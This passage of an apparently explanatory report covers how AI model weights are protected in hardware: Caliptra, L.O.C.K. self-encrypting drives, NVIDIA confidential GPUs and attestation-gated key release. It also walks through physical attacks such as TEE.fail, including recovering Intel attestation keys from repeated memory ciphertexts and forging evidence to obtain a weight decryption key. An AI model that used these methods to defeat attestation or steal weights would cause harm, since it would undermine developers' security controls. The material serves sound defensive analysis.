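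A, C:      hash(hash(start, A), C)
```

A verifier recomputes the result from a log of the updates. The log needs no protection of its own, because a false entry would give a different result.

### The key vault and the mailbox

Caliptra keeps its most important keys in the *key vault*, a set of slots that only its encryption circuits can read. Firmware gives a circuit a slot number and never handles the key itself. The hardware empties the vault if a serious error occurs and before it opens Caliptra's debug port. In the debug case, it also replaces the UDS with a publicly known value. A chip in debug mode therefore can't sign anything with its normal identity.

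The mailbox is a 128 KiB buffer. To use it, another part of the chip takes a lock, writes a command and its data, and waits for the response. The hardware identifies the sender and ignores other senders until the lock is released. For example, when a key service sends a GPU a random challenge, the GPU's firmware can pass it to Caliptra through the mailbox. Caliptra signs the challenge and returns the signature, but the signing key stays inside Caliptra.

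Caliptra isn't designed to encrypt large amounts of data, so it doesn't protect weights in a GPU's memory or on their way there. Other circuits have to do that, and they need keys. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a project by engineers from Marvell and Altera to have Caliptra supply those keys to circuits that encrypt memory and PCIe traffic. The engineers planned to release version 1.0 of the project's protocol in October 2026.

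### Version 2 controls what the chip runs

In passive mode, Caliptra checks its own firmware but only records what the surrounding chip runs. Version 2.0, released in April 2025, added an optional *subsystem* that can also stop the chip from running unapproved firmware. The subsystem includes controllers for the fuses and life-cycle states, and a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), for the chip maker's firmware.

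In subsystem mode, a management controller on the motherboard sends the firmware over an I3C connection. Caliptra's own firmware arrives first, followed by a signed list of approved hashes and then the MCU's firmware. Caliptra puts the MCU's firmware in memory that the MCU can't yet access, and lets the MCU run it only after checking that its hash is on the list. The MCU then fetches firmware for the rest of the chip and requests Caliptra's approval for each piece.

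Version 2.0 also added post-quantum ML-DSA signatures, and Caliptra's certificates now carry one alongside a conventional signature. Earlier versions could require LMS signatures, a hash-based type that OpenTitan's engineers had avoided because of the risk of reusing a one-time key. Each LMS key in Caliptra contains enough one-time keys for 32,768 signatures.

Version 2.1 followed in October 2025. It added ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and protected both algorithms against side-channel attacks (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). ML-KEM matters for weights because a thief could record an encrypted key exchange today and decrypt it once quantum computers are powerful enough. These algorithms need a lot of circuitry. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, counts 1.64 million logic gates in the version 2.0 subsystem, nearly a third of them in the post-quantum accelerator.

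Version 2.2 adds USB as another way to load firmware. lowRISC has helped to extend Caliptra's hardware tests for this version.

### A drive full of weights leaves the server

Cloud companies usually destroy old storage drives because they don't trust the drives to erase themselves properly. Huffman and Prewitt (2024) introduced a project called L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management) to fix this. It is now an optional part of Caliptra 2.1 for storage controllers.

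L.O.C.K. works with self-encrypting drives, which encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out. They use a *media key*, and normally the drive's firmware manages it, so a bug in the firmware can expose it. With L.O.C.K., Caliptra loads the media key into the encryption circuit, and the drive's firmware never has access to it. The specification from Open Compute Project (2025) protects the media key with a secret that depends on several others:

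```
epoch key = KDF(hard epoch key, soft epoch key)
secret    = KDF(epoch key, data protection key,
                multi-party keys)
```

The hard epoch key comes from the UDS and a separate seed in the fuses, while the soft epoch key is an ordinary value in flash. The data's owner controls the data protection key. Each multi-party key belongs to another party who must also agree before the drive can decrypt anything. These keys are encrypted with the help of an *access key* that the drive never stores permanently.

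Suppose a drive holds model weights and has one multi-party key. The developer's remote key service stores the access key for that key. A thief pulls the drive out of the server, so the drive loses power.

| Item | Where it is now | Can the thief get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | On the drive | Yes |
| Encrypted media key | On the drive | Yes |
| Soft epoch key | In flash | Yes |
| Ingredients of the hard epoch key | In fuses | Perhaps, by taking the controller apart |
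| Access key | On the key service | Not from the drive |
| Unencrypted media key | Nowhere | No |

A thief who reads all the flash and fuses in a laboratory still lacks the access key. The designers assumed that the thief may have a state's resources, the drive's design files and the vendor's signing keys.

The thief could instead connect the drive to another computer and request the access key from the key service. Attestation alone wouldn't prevent this, because the stolen drive is genuine. The service must also either detect that the drive has left its server or refuse requests from unfamiliar machines. If the service sends the key, it encrypts the key for the drive's Caliptra block, so the computer in between can't read it.

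The multi-party keys are optional, and without them the weights' protection depends mainly on the data protection key. In older types of drive, a password may protect that key, and a thief who took the whole server might find the password on it. Another approach is to supply the media keys from outside the drive. Trusted Computing Group's *Key Per IO Security Subsystem Class SSC Specification FAQ* explains that such a drive loses its keys when the power goes off, which makes stealing it useless. The group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026) is a standard for multi-party authorization.

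L.O.C.K. doesn't protect weights from an intruder on the running server, because the drive decrypts whatever the server reads. Developers still need to encrypt the weight file itself. If they do both, a thief who has the drive can't read the weights with a leaked file key alone, because the drive's encryption also protects them.

L.O.C.K. offers a more reliable way to erase data on a drive that the operator still has. The operator can destroy the seed in the fuses by setting all its bits to 1, which makes every media key that depended on it unrecoverable. Caliptra can then report that the seed is gone.

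The Open Compute Project describes L.O.C.K. as a commitment for Google's and Microsoft's storage products but doesn't name the products. In August 2026, the program for the group's annual summit listed a talk by Samsung engineers on the remaining gaps between L.O.C.K. and the FIPS requirements.

### NCC Group's 2023 assessment

Before Caliptra 1.0 came out in February 2024, Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to review the firmware. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) covers the ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime firmware. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the review in August and September 2023. The RTL was outside the formal scope, but they consulted it when necessary.

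They reported 26 findings:

| Severity | Findings | Fixed by October 13, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | – |
| High | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 5 | 5 |
| Low | 6 | 6 |
| Informational | 13 | 12 |

The Caliptra team accepted the risk of the remaining informational finding.

One of the high-severity flaws could have defeated secure boot. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the surrounding chip, and the lock that should have kept their uses of it separate had a gap. A malicious component in that chip could interfere at the right moment, so that Caliptra verified a clean firmware image but loaded a malicious one. The other flaw affected attestation. A request on behalf of one component could change the keys Caliptra derived for another, so a response could contain a public key that didn't match its signature.

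The reviewers praised the choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. They found only one memory-corruption flaw, of low severity. But the code had hundreds of sections marked "unsafe", where not all of Rust's guarantees apply, and the reviewers didn't have time to check them all.

They were less satisfied with the protection against fault injection. It covered only ROM functions that a programmer had marked, and it didn't protect reads of important values from memory or fuses. The team improved it, but Kisliakov and colleagues still recommended hardware sensors, because software only lowers an attacker's chance of success on each attempt. The assessment doesn't cover code added since 2023, and MacDonald and colleagues' AI agents found further flaws in that code.

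### Which AI processors contain Caliptra?

The founders' statements about Caliptra don't name an AI processor, or any other product, that contains it. At the launch in 2022, AMD promised to remain an active participant, and NVIDIA said it was working with Caliptra on security protocols. Google described a block that everyone could trust across many kinds of chip.

Microsoft has said the most about Caliptra. Its *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* presents Caliptra as part of the company's security work but doesn't name a chip that contains it. Kelly's presentation lists Caliptra next to the Azure Integrated HSM, a key-guarding chip that Microsoft put in all new Azure servers in 2025, but doesn't state that the HSM contains Caliptra.

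Most of these statements predate the newest accelerators, such as Microsoft's Maia 200 and the Instinct MI400 series that AMD (2026) launched in July. They therefore don't show whether those chips, Google's TPUs or NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs contain Caliptra. NVIDIA advertises hardware-based attestation for its GPUs, but a proprietary root of trust can provide that too.

A customer with access to a chip could look at its certificates. Caliptra's specification requires the vendor to put the name "Caliptra 1.0 IDevID" in the certificate for the chip's permanent identity. Finding that name would show that the vendor claims to use Caliptra, but not that it integrated the block correctly.

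### What the chip maker can get wrong

The chip maker has to supply the signals and parts that Caliptra needs from the surrounding chip. The specification doesn't cover the physical layout, the analog parts, or the testing and setup after manufacture.

In passive mode, the surrounding chip's start-up code loads Caliptra's firmware and reports the first hashes. Kisliakov and colleagues point out that measurement then really starts with this code, not Caliptra. If the code reports a false hash, Caliptra signs it. Caliptra's threat model lists this attack but gives no countermeasure.

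The chip maker has to stop all updatable code from reading the fuses that hold Caliptra's secrets. It must also give every chip its own unique device secret (UDS) and keep no copy that a thief could steal. During manufacture, an attacker who can intercept a chip's certificate request might substitute their own, and the vendor would then certify the attacker's key as belonging to a genuine chip.

**Debug ports.** Caliptra reads a signal on the chip to determine whether debugging is on. If a GPU had two debug ports and its maker connected only one of them to that signal, someone could read weights from the GPU's memory through the other. Caliptra would still attest that debugging was off, and all the hashes and signatures would be correct.

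Caliptra's threat model relies on environmental monitoring to detect many fault-injection attacks, but the chip maker decides which sensors to add. The chip maker also supplies the physical noise source for Caliptra's random numbers, and predictable numbers would weaken the keys.

**Resets.** After a full restart, Caliptra derives its keys again and reloads its firmware. After a *warm reset*, it skips both steps because the keys and firmware are still in place. Kisliakov and colleagues warned that a malicious part of the surrounding chip could start a firmware update and trigger a warm reset halfway through, leaving Caliptra in a state its designers hadn't planned for. The current specification allows Caliptra to stop working until the next full restart if a warm reset interrupts its start-up code. The chip maker must also force a full restart when a chip leaves debug mode, so that nothing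 an attacker changed in that mode carries over into normal operation.

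## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs: releasing weights only to an attested machine

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have a proprietary root of trust, which checks the GPU's firmware and signs evidence about it. Since the Hopper generation, they have had a confidential mode that prevents the server's operator from accessing the memory where weights are in use. According to *Confidential Compute*, NVIDIA's list of its posts on the subject, this mode became available on the H100 for early testing in July 2023 and for general use in April 2024.

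A developer can encrypt a model's weights and release the key only to a machine whose attestation shows that it is in this mode and running approved software. For example, NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI protect model weights this way on customers' premises.

### Who has to trust what

Pattern Labs and Anthropic design their system for three parties: the model's owner, the cloud company that runs the servers, and the user who sends prompts. Each party treats the other two as possible attackers. The table shows what the owner, here the developer, must trust when it rents NVIDIA GPUs. A hypervisor is the program that divides a server into virtual machines.

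| Component | Who controls it | Must the developer trust it with the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for the encrypted file | Cloud company | No |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Cloud company | No |
| CPU and its TEE | Intel or AMD | Yes |
| GPU and its firmware | NVIDIA | Yes |
| Program inside the TEE | Whoever writes and builds it | Yes |
| Attestation service and lists of approved hashes | NVIDIA, the CPU maker and the developer | Yes, because a wrong approval releases the key |
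| Key service | Developer or cloud company | Yes |

The program inside the TEE loads and runs the model. It contains no secrets, because an attacker could find them by taking the program apart, and the same program can serve many models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all three parties to be able to read its source code.

If one party builds the program alone, the others can't verify it just by reading the source. The cloud company could add a function that copies the weights, or the developer could add one that records users' prompts. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source always yields an identical file. Each party can then build its own copy and check that the hash matches the one in the attestation.

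### From cloud storage to the GPU

On a server with NVIDIA GPUs, the weights and their key take the following path:

1. The developer encrypts the weight file with a data key, wraps that key and puts the file in cloud storage.
2. The server starts, and each GPU resets into confidential mode. The GPU erases its memory, blocks outside access to it and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The hypervisor starts a *confidential virtual machine* (CVM), a virtual machine inside the CPU's TEE. The CPU encrypts the CVM's memory and measures the software in it.
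4. NVIDIA's driver, the software that controls the GPU, runs inside the CVM. It agrees on a secret with the GPU, which protects their later messages, and requests a signed attestation report.
5. A verifier checks the signatures and certificates on the CPU's and GPU's reports and compares the hashes with approved values.
6. The program in the CVM sends its evidence to the key service. If the evidence is acceptable, the service returns the data key in encrypted form.
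7. The program copies the encrypted weight file into the CVM and decrypts it there.
8. The driver encrypts the weights again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.

In step 4, an attacker might replay an old report from when the GPU was running good firmware. To prevent this, every request contains a new random number that the GPU must include in the report it signs (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*).

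The approved values in step 5 come from NVIDIA, which publishes a signed list of expected hashes with each version of its driver and firmware. The developer can send the reports to NVIDIA's attestation service or run a verifier inside the CVM. If the verifier runs inside the CVM, the CPU's evidence must cover it, or an attacker could replace it with one that approves any GPU.

In step 8, the GPU can't read the CVM's private memory, so the driver puts the encrypted weights in a *bounce buffer*, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can access. The host can also read the buffer, but the data in it is encrypted. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a faster method for Blackwell, in which the hardware encrypts the PCIe link itself and the GPU reads the CVM's memory directly. This method requires a CPU that supports the same standards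 as the GPU.

The weights are therefore unencrypted in both the CVM and the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which the weights are unencrypted only in the accelerator. The key service gives the data key directly to the accelerator, and the CPU forwards encrypted data that it can't read.

### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for the key service:

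| Location | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's own key service | It may already support rules based on attestation | The cloud company, or a thief with the developer's administrator account, can get around the rules |
| A machine the developer controls | The cloud company can't change the rules | The developer has to build the service, protect its keys and check attestations correctly |
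| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Some TEEs have no permanent storage |

NVIDIA's reference design for confidential virtual machines also leaves the model's owner in control of the keys. This is safer than relying on the cloud company, but checking attestations is difficult. If the key service validates a signature incorrectly, an attacker can substitute a malicious program and still receive the key.

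According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the third option. Without permanent storage, the service has to run continuously and keep the key in the TEE's encrypted memory. A power failure would then destroy the key, so the developer would need a second protected copy elsewhere.

Developers also need to limit how much they encrypt under each key, because a cipher is safe only up to a certain amount of data per key. Weight files are so large that a developer who reuses a key for many models could exceed that limit.

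### What the GPU's root of trust contributes

Nertney traces NVIDIA's firmware protection to the V100 GPU, which could detect altered firmware. The T4 then encrypted its firmware to make it harder for attackers to study, and the Ampere generation added an external chip that could reject firmware NVIDIA had revoked.

NVIDIA hasn't published a full specification of the confidential mode, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed it for the H100 from patents, forum posts and experiments with the driver. On boards with the external chip, both that chip and fixed code in the GPU check the firmware of the GPU's first security processor. This processor then checks the firmware of a second one, which manages the GPU. A third processor, SEC2, apparently switches on the confidential mode and produces the attestation report.

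NVIDIA burns a unique private key into every H100 and, according to Nertney, destroys all other copies during manufacture. The GPU combines its permanent secret with firmware measurements to derive the key that signs attestation reports, much as DICE does. Each report can hold 64 measurements.

The confidential mode also disables the GPU's debug port, prevents the server's remote-management chip from reaching customers' data, and turns off performance counters, which could reveal what the GPU is doing. A separate developer mode leaves the counters on, so a key service shouldn't release real weights to a GPU in that mode.

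To test the GPU's firewall, Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million control-register addresses from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a nonzero value, compared with about 0.02% (1,042 addresses) in confidential mode. The researchers couldn't determine what most of those 1,042 registers do and asked NVIDIA why the registers remain visible.

They also examined how data travels between the CVM and the GPU. The two sides derive 44 keys from their shared secret, but the driver leaves some information about its commands unencrypted. An intruder on the host could use this to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers did not extract any weights.

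However, weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. The relevant parts of CUDA are closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could only infer how it protects the weights. Outsiders can read Caliptra's code to see how it handles keys, but they have to trust NVIDIA to protect the weights along much of the path between the CVM and the GPU's memory.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

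The three generations differ most in how they protect the links between GPUs:

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected domain |
| NVLink between GPUs | Unencrypted in 8-GPU mode | Encrypted | Inside the protected domain |
| High-bandwidth memory | Unencrypted | Unencrypted | Not specified |
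| Physical attacks covered | Interposers on PCIe and CPU memory | Same as Hopper | Not specified |
| Physical attacks excluded | "Sophisticated" ones | Same as Hopper | Not specified |

**Hopper.** Each H100 in the server that Gu and colleagues tested has 80 GB of memory, so a one-terabyte model would have to be split across GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink. In 2023, Nertney wrote that the H100's encryption would stop taps on both PCIe and NVLink. In the corresponding passage of the 2025 paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur mention only PCIe, and they state that NVLink traffic in Hopper's eight-GPU mode is unencrypted.

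During inference, those links mostly carry intermediate results. But if software loads the weights onto one GPU and copies them to the others, a tap on NVLink could record the weights too.

Blackwell uses special circuits to encrypt NVLink traffic at nearly the link's full speed, according to an answer in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The feature wasn't ready for the B200 GPU when the thread began. By July 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed it for the B200 and B300 server platforms.

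With **Vera Rubin**, NVIDIA extends protection to a whole rack and offers a "bare-metal" option, in which an AI developer verifies and runs dedicated machines without having to trust the company that hosts them. On its product page, NVIDIA promises to protect GPU memory but doesn't specify whether that means encryption or only access control.

Encrypting high-bandwidth memory would be much harder than encrypting NVLink because the encryption circuits would need to handle about six times as much data per second. VentureBeat reports that each Rubin GPU has about 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 3.6 terabytes per second over NVLink.

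In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection only against "basic physical attacks", such as interposers on PCIe and on the CPU's memory. Researchers later used a memory interposer to forge attestations in the TEE.fail attack. The white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" without defining them, but Gu and colleagues take the term to include opening the GPU package.

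### Why Blackwell needs a trusted CPU

A Blackwell GPU can't protect weights from a CPU that an attacker controls. Its memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the CPU (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*).

The CVM contains the driver, the keys for communicating with the GPU and, during loading, the weights. It also has full control over the GPU's configuration. An attacker who breaks into the CVM can therefore copy the weights before they reach the GPU, or command the GPU to send them back. The GPU would encrypt the weights before sending them, but the attacker would have the key to decrypt them.

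CPU makers have had to fix many flaws in these TEEs. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of security flaws in AMD's version and four in Intel's. The fixes are usually firmware updates, so the key service should check the CPU's firmware version as well as the GPU's.

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend AI processors, removes the CPU from the trusted part of the system. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, so it can block the host even if an attacker controls all the host's software. The CPU still delivers data and starts jobs, but it doesn't need access to unencrypted weights.

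An attacker who controls the untrusted CPU could still steal the weights by combining approved operations. Suppose one operation copies data within the accelerator's memory and another sends results to the user. The attacker might use the first to copy weights into the area for results, and the second to send them out. Ascend-CC addresses this with *task sequence attestation*, in which the accelerator's firmware verifies the order of operations as well as each operation's code.

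Thiergart and colleagues call Ascend-CC promising and note that current commercial accelerators have no defense against such combinations. Removing the CPU would also mean that flaws in its TEE no longer matter to the weights. But the accelerator's firmware would have to do more, and a flaw in it could expose everything.

### The cost in speed

In July 2026, NVIDIA published measurements for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a language model with 397 billion parameters. It ran the model with and without confidential computing on an HGX B300 server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs and Intel's TEE. Each request had a prompt of either 1,024 or 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) and an answer of 1,024 tokens. The table shows how much output per GPU fell with confidential computing on.

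| Simultaneous requests | Loss with short prompts | Loss with long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 tests reached that level. The average loss was 3.9% and the largest was 7.5%. With a 7.5% loss, a developer would need about eight extra GPUs for every 100 to produce the same output. Those GPUs would be a small expense for protecting a model that cost many millions of dollars to train.

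Most of the performance loss comes from the extra work of securely sending each job to the GPU. The loss is smaller for larger jobs because the GPU computes for longer before it needs the next one. This may be why performance usually dropped less with long prompts than with short ones. Slower transfers between CPU and GPU also reduce performance, but mainly for programs that constantly move data.

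NVIDIA tested with software that had several improvements for confidential mode, so an older installation may lose more performance. Both runs were inside a virtual machine, so the figures exclude any slowdown from virtualization itself. NVIDIA did not publish the effect on the time before the first word of an answer, or on the time to load the weights. The whole weight file has to cross the encrypted link at start-up, but a server that runs for weeks seldom repeats this.

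### Attacks that fail and attacks that succeed

If the hardware works as intended, attempts to steal the weights should have these results:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| A technician steals a disk with the weight file | The file is unusable without the data key |
| A curious operator reads the server's memory from the host | The operator finds only encrypted data |
| An operator loads altered firmware onto the GPU | The GPU rejects it because the signature is invalid |
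| An operator loads old firmware that NVIDIA signed | The GPU may run it, but the key service can reject its hash |
| A thief pulls out a running GPU | The GPU loses the weights and its temporary keys |
| A user exploits a bug in the approved program | The attacker may be able to read the weights |
| An intruder takes over the key service | The intruder can decrypt any copy of the weights |
| An authorized employee approves a malicious program | The program receives the key with valid attestation |

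Attestation usually happens only once, when the machine starts, so a later break-in doesn't trigger a new check. Restarting machines regularly would force new checks, but it wouldn't recover weights already stolen.

The key service must also reject versions of the program that the developer has retired. Otherwise, an attacker can run a retired version with a known flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

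An attacker could also take over the computers that build the program and insert malicious code before anyone calculates the approved hash. The malicious version would then pass every later attestation. Independent reproducible builds would expose the tampering, unless the attacker had also changed the source code or tools that everyone uses.

Developers commonly finish training outside a TEE, which leaves an unencrypted copy of the weights on their own systems. A dishonest employee with access to the training cluster can copy those weights without attacking the inference servers or requesting the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted copy once the encrypted one is ready or training the model inside a TEE from the start.

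## TEE.fail and other physical attacks on hardware that handles weights

On October 28, 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that steals the key an Intel server uses to prove that it is running a genuine TEE. With that key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one and request the decryption key for a weight file from a key service. The attacker needs physical access to only one server, which can be their own.

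### Equal data, equal ciphertext

A server's CPU encrypts whatever a TEE writes to memory. The memory modules plug into slots, so someone with physical access can place an interposer between a module and its slot and record the traffic. The recording should be useless without the encryption key.

Intel and AMD servers mix the memory address into the encryption, so the same data gives different ciphertexts at different addresses. But they don't mix in anything that changes with each write. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that the same data at the same address therefore gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. This is called *deterministic* encryption.

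The table shows five writes by an imaginary program, with made-up values cut to four digits. The last column shows what would happen if the encryption also used a new number for every write.

| Write | Address | Data | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a new number each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0000 | 8c1f | 70d4 |
| 2 | A | ffff | 27ad | e530 |
| 3 | A | 0000 | 8c1f | 419b |
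| 4 | A | 0000 | 8c1f | d7c2 |
| 5 | B | 0000 | b36e | 06fa |

The attacker sees the addresses and ciphertexts but not the data. In the deterministic column, 8c1f appears three times at address A, so writes 1, 3 and 4 must have contained the same data. If the attacker also knows that the program always starts by setting A to zero, they can recognize 8c1f as 0000 whenever it appears at that address. With enough observations, the attacker can compile a dictionary for the address. The last column has no repeats, so a dictionary would not help the attacker.

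Intel (2026) describes this limit in a technical paper on its memory protection. Each 64-byte line of memory has four 16-byte blocks, and an attacker can build a separate dictionary for each block. The encryption keeps data confidential only from someone who sees each ciphertext once, such as a thief who pulls the memory modules out of a server.

Intel's earlier TEE for PCs didn't have this weakness. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects individual programs, and its PC version used an input that changed with every write:

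```
PC version:       ciphertext = E(key, address, changing input, data)
server version:   ciphertext = E(key, address, data)
```

The PC version could protect at most 512 MB of memory. *TEE.fail* reports that Intel gave up the stronger encryption to raise that limit to 1 TB on servers. The server version also lost its protection against replay, in which an attacker records the ciphertext of an old value and puts it back later. The CPU decrypts the old value and can't tell that it is out of date. The TEE.fail attack only reads memory, so it doesn't depend on replay, but an attacker who can write to memory may exploit it.

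### From repeated ciphertexts to a signing key

A dictionary is only practical if the data at an address has few possible values. Weights usually have far too many, because a 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which allows 2^128 combinations. Chuang and colleagues instead attacked a calculation that processes a secret a few bits at a time.

Attestation on Intel servers depends on the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies for each machine. A small Intel program inside SGX holds this key and uses it to create ECDSA signatures. Each signature needs a new secret random number, k. If h is the hash of the message and d is the private key, the signature consists of a number r, which the program calculates from k, and a number s:

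```
signature:    s = (h + r × d) / k
rearranged:   d = (s × k − h) / r
```

(All the arithmetic is modulo a large public number.) Since h, r and s are public, anyone who learns k for one signature can calculate the private key.

To find r, the program multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by k. It first prepares a table of small multiples of the point, then works through k in groups of a few bits, picking one table entry for each group. If each group had two bits, the table would have four entries, and the attacker would need to tell only four ciphertexts apart. Chuang and colleagues matched ciphertexts to table entries, worked out k group by group, and recovered the Provisioning Certification Key from a single signing operation.

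Researchers ran the TEE.fail attack on fifth-generation Intel Xeon servers with every security update installed. Intel's attestation system rated the machines "UpToDate", its best status. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as platforms to which the method applies.

The researchers also tested AMD's Zen 5 server processors. AMD had introduced a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the host's software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but an interposer can still read the same ciphertexts from the wires. The researchers extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a CVM. OpenSSL's code takes the same time whatever the key is, to prevent timing attacks, but the ciphertexts still repeat. This key belonged to software in the CVM. Some news reports said that TEE.fail also extracted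 AMD's attestation keys, but in their own summary the researchers claim to have extracted attestation keys only from Intel.

The equipment for TEE.fail, mostly second-hand, cost less than $1,000. Earlier estimates put such a setup at about $170,000, a figure that Chuang and colleagues trace to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020). The attack in that paper, Membuster, recorded which memory addresses a protected program used, which was possible because servers don't encrypt addresses.

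According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), TEE.fail takes three minutes and requires control of the server's operating system kernel. The server's operator already has that control, but a burglar in a data center would have to obtain it separately.

### GPU evidence from another computer

A service that releases decryption keys for weights on NVIDIA GPUs checks one report from the CPU and another from the GPU, but the GPU's report doesn't prove which CVM is using the GPU. The service relies on approved software in the CVM to establish this, and only the CPU's report shows that this software is running. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can therefore pair the forgery with a real report from any suitable GPU.

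Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in Intel CVMs. They presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. They tested two applications, one that hosted Jupyter notebooks (interactive documents that contain code) and one that was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without a TEE.

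| What the verifier checks | Result | What is really happening |
|---|---|---|
| The CPU report has a signature that leads back to Intel | Pass | The attacker signed it with a stolen key |
| The software's hash is on the approved list | Pass | The attacker copied the hash into the report |
| The GPU is genuine and in confidential mode | Pass | The GPU is in another computer |

TEE.fail placed its interposer on the CPU's memory and did not read any memory inside the GPU. The attack also left the GPU's own keys and firmware checks intact.

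A thief could steal the weights without reading the GPU's memory. Suppose the thief has a copy of the encrypted weight file, and the developer's key service releases the data key to any up-to-date Intel server with a confidential GPU. The thief sends the service forged attestation evidence containing their own public key. The service encrypts the data key to that public key, and the thief can then decrypt the whole model on an ordinary computer.

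The researchers did not try this on a model, but they carried out a similar attack on Secret, a blockchain network whose computers share a master key inside SGX. They used the interposer to read one computer's private key, then used that key to obtain the master key. They could have used forged attestation, but chose this method to show that protecting Intel's attestation programs alone wouldn't be enough. In a weight-serving system, the corresponding target would be the private key that the CVM uses to decrypt the key service's reply.

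### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two similar attacks came out shortly before TEE.fail. Both worked only on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Method | Passive: records ciphertexts | Active: redirects memory accesses | Passive: records ciphertexts |
| TEEs affected | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
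| Result | Secrets in SGX, including attestation keys | Read and write access to SGX memory; possible loss of confidentiality and integrity on AMD | Intel attestation keys; software's signing keys on AMD |

TDX and SEV-SNP are Intel's and AMD's technologies for confidential virtual machines (CVMs). The change to DDR5 mattered for AI because, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports, NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on those CVMs.

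Battering RAM makes two addresses point to the same memory location. One address belongs to the TEE and the attacker controls the other, which lets the attacker bypass the CPU's access restrictions. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the interposer costs less than 50 euros. Intel and AMD had already released software fixes for BadRAM, a related attack from 2024. Intel's firmware, for example, checks for duplicate addresses before it enables confidential computing. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a 2026 paper on AMD processors, notes that an interposer can evade a check that runs only at start-up.

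Newer Intel processors have an optional integrity mode that stores a short authentication code with every line of memory. Intel recommends it as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The code depends on the address and the encryption key, so data from elsewhere in memory fails the check. The mode doesn't stop replay, because an old value and its old code still match when both are restored to their original address. It also can't stop WireTap or TEE.fail, which read memory traffic without altering it.

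### Intel and AMD call it out of scope

Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that it considers such attacks out of scope. It had said the same about WireTap and Battering RAM, and declined to give them CVE numbers, the usual public identifiers for vulnerabilities. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD said it would not release mitigations for Battering RAM, and it took the same position on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

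Wombatech reports that NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, although NVIDIA promised in its 2025 white paper to protect against interposers on the CPU's memory. NVIDIA can't provide that protection by itself because Intel and AMD make the memory encryption in their processors.

Chuang and colleagues agree that manufacturers designed server TEEs for data centers with a trustworthy operator, but they object that many customers use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. They found this most often among blockchain services, some of which let anyone join with a computer at home as long as it passes attestation. Physical attacks no longer require expensive laboratories, a requirement that defenders of such services had cited.

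The manufacturers had already excluded physical attacks like these from what their hardware protects against, and Intel cites a 2021 paper to that effect. But an AI developer that rents servers wants protection from the cloud company's technicians, and this exclusion removes much of it. Even if the developer has to trust the operator not to open a server, confidential computing still protects the weights from remote intruders and from employees without physical access.

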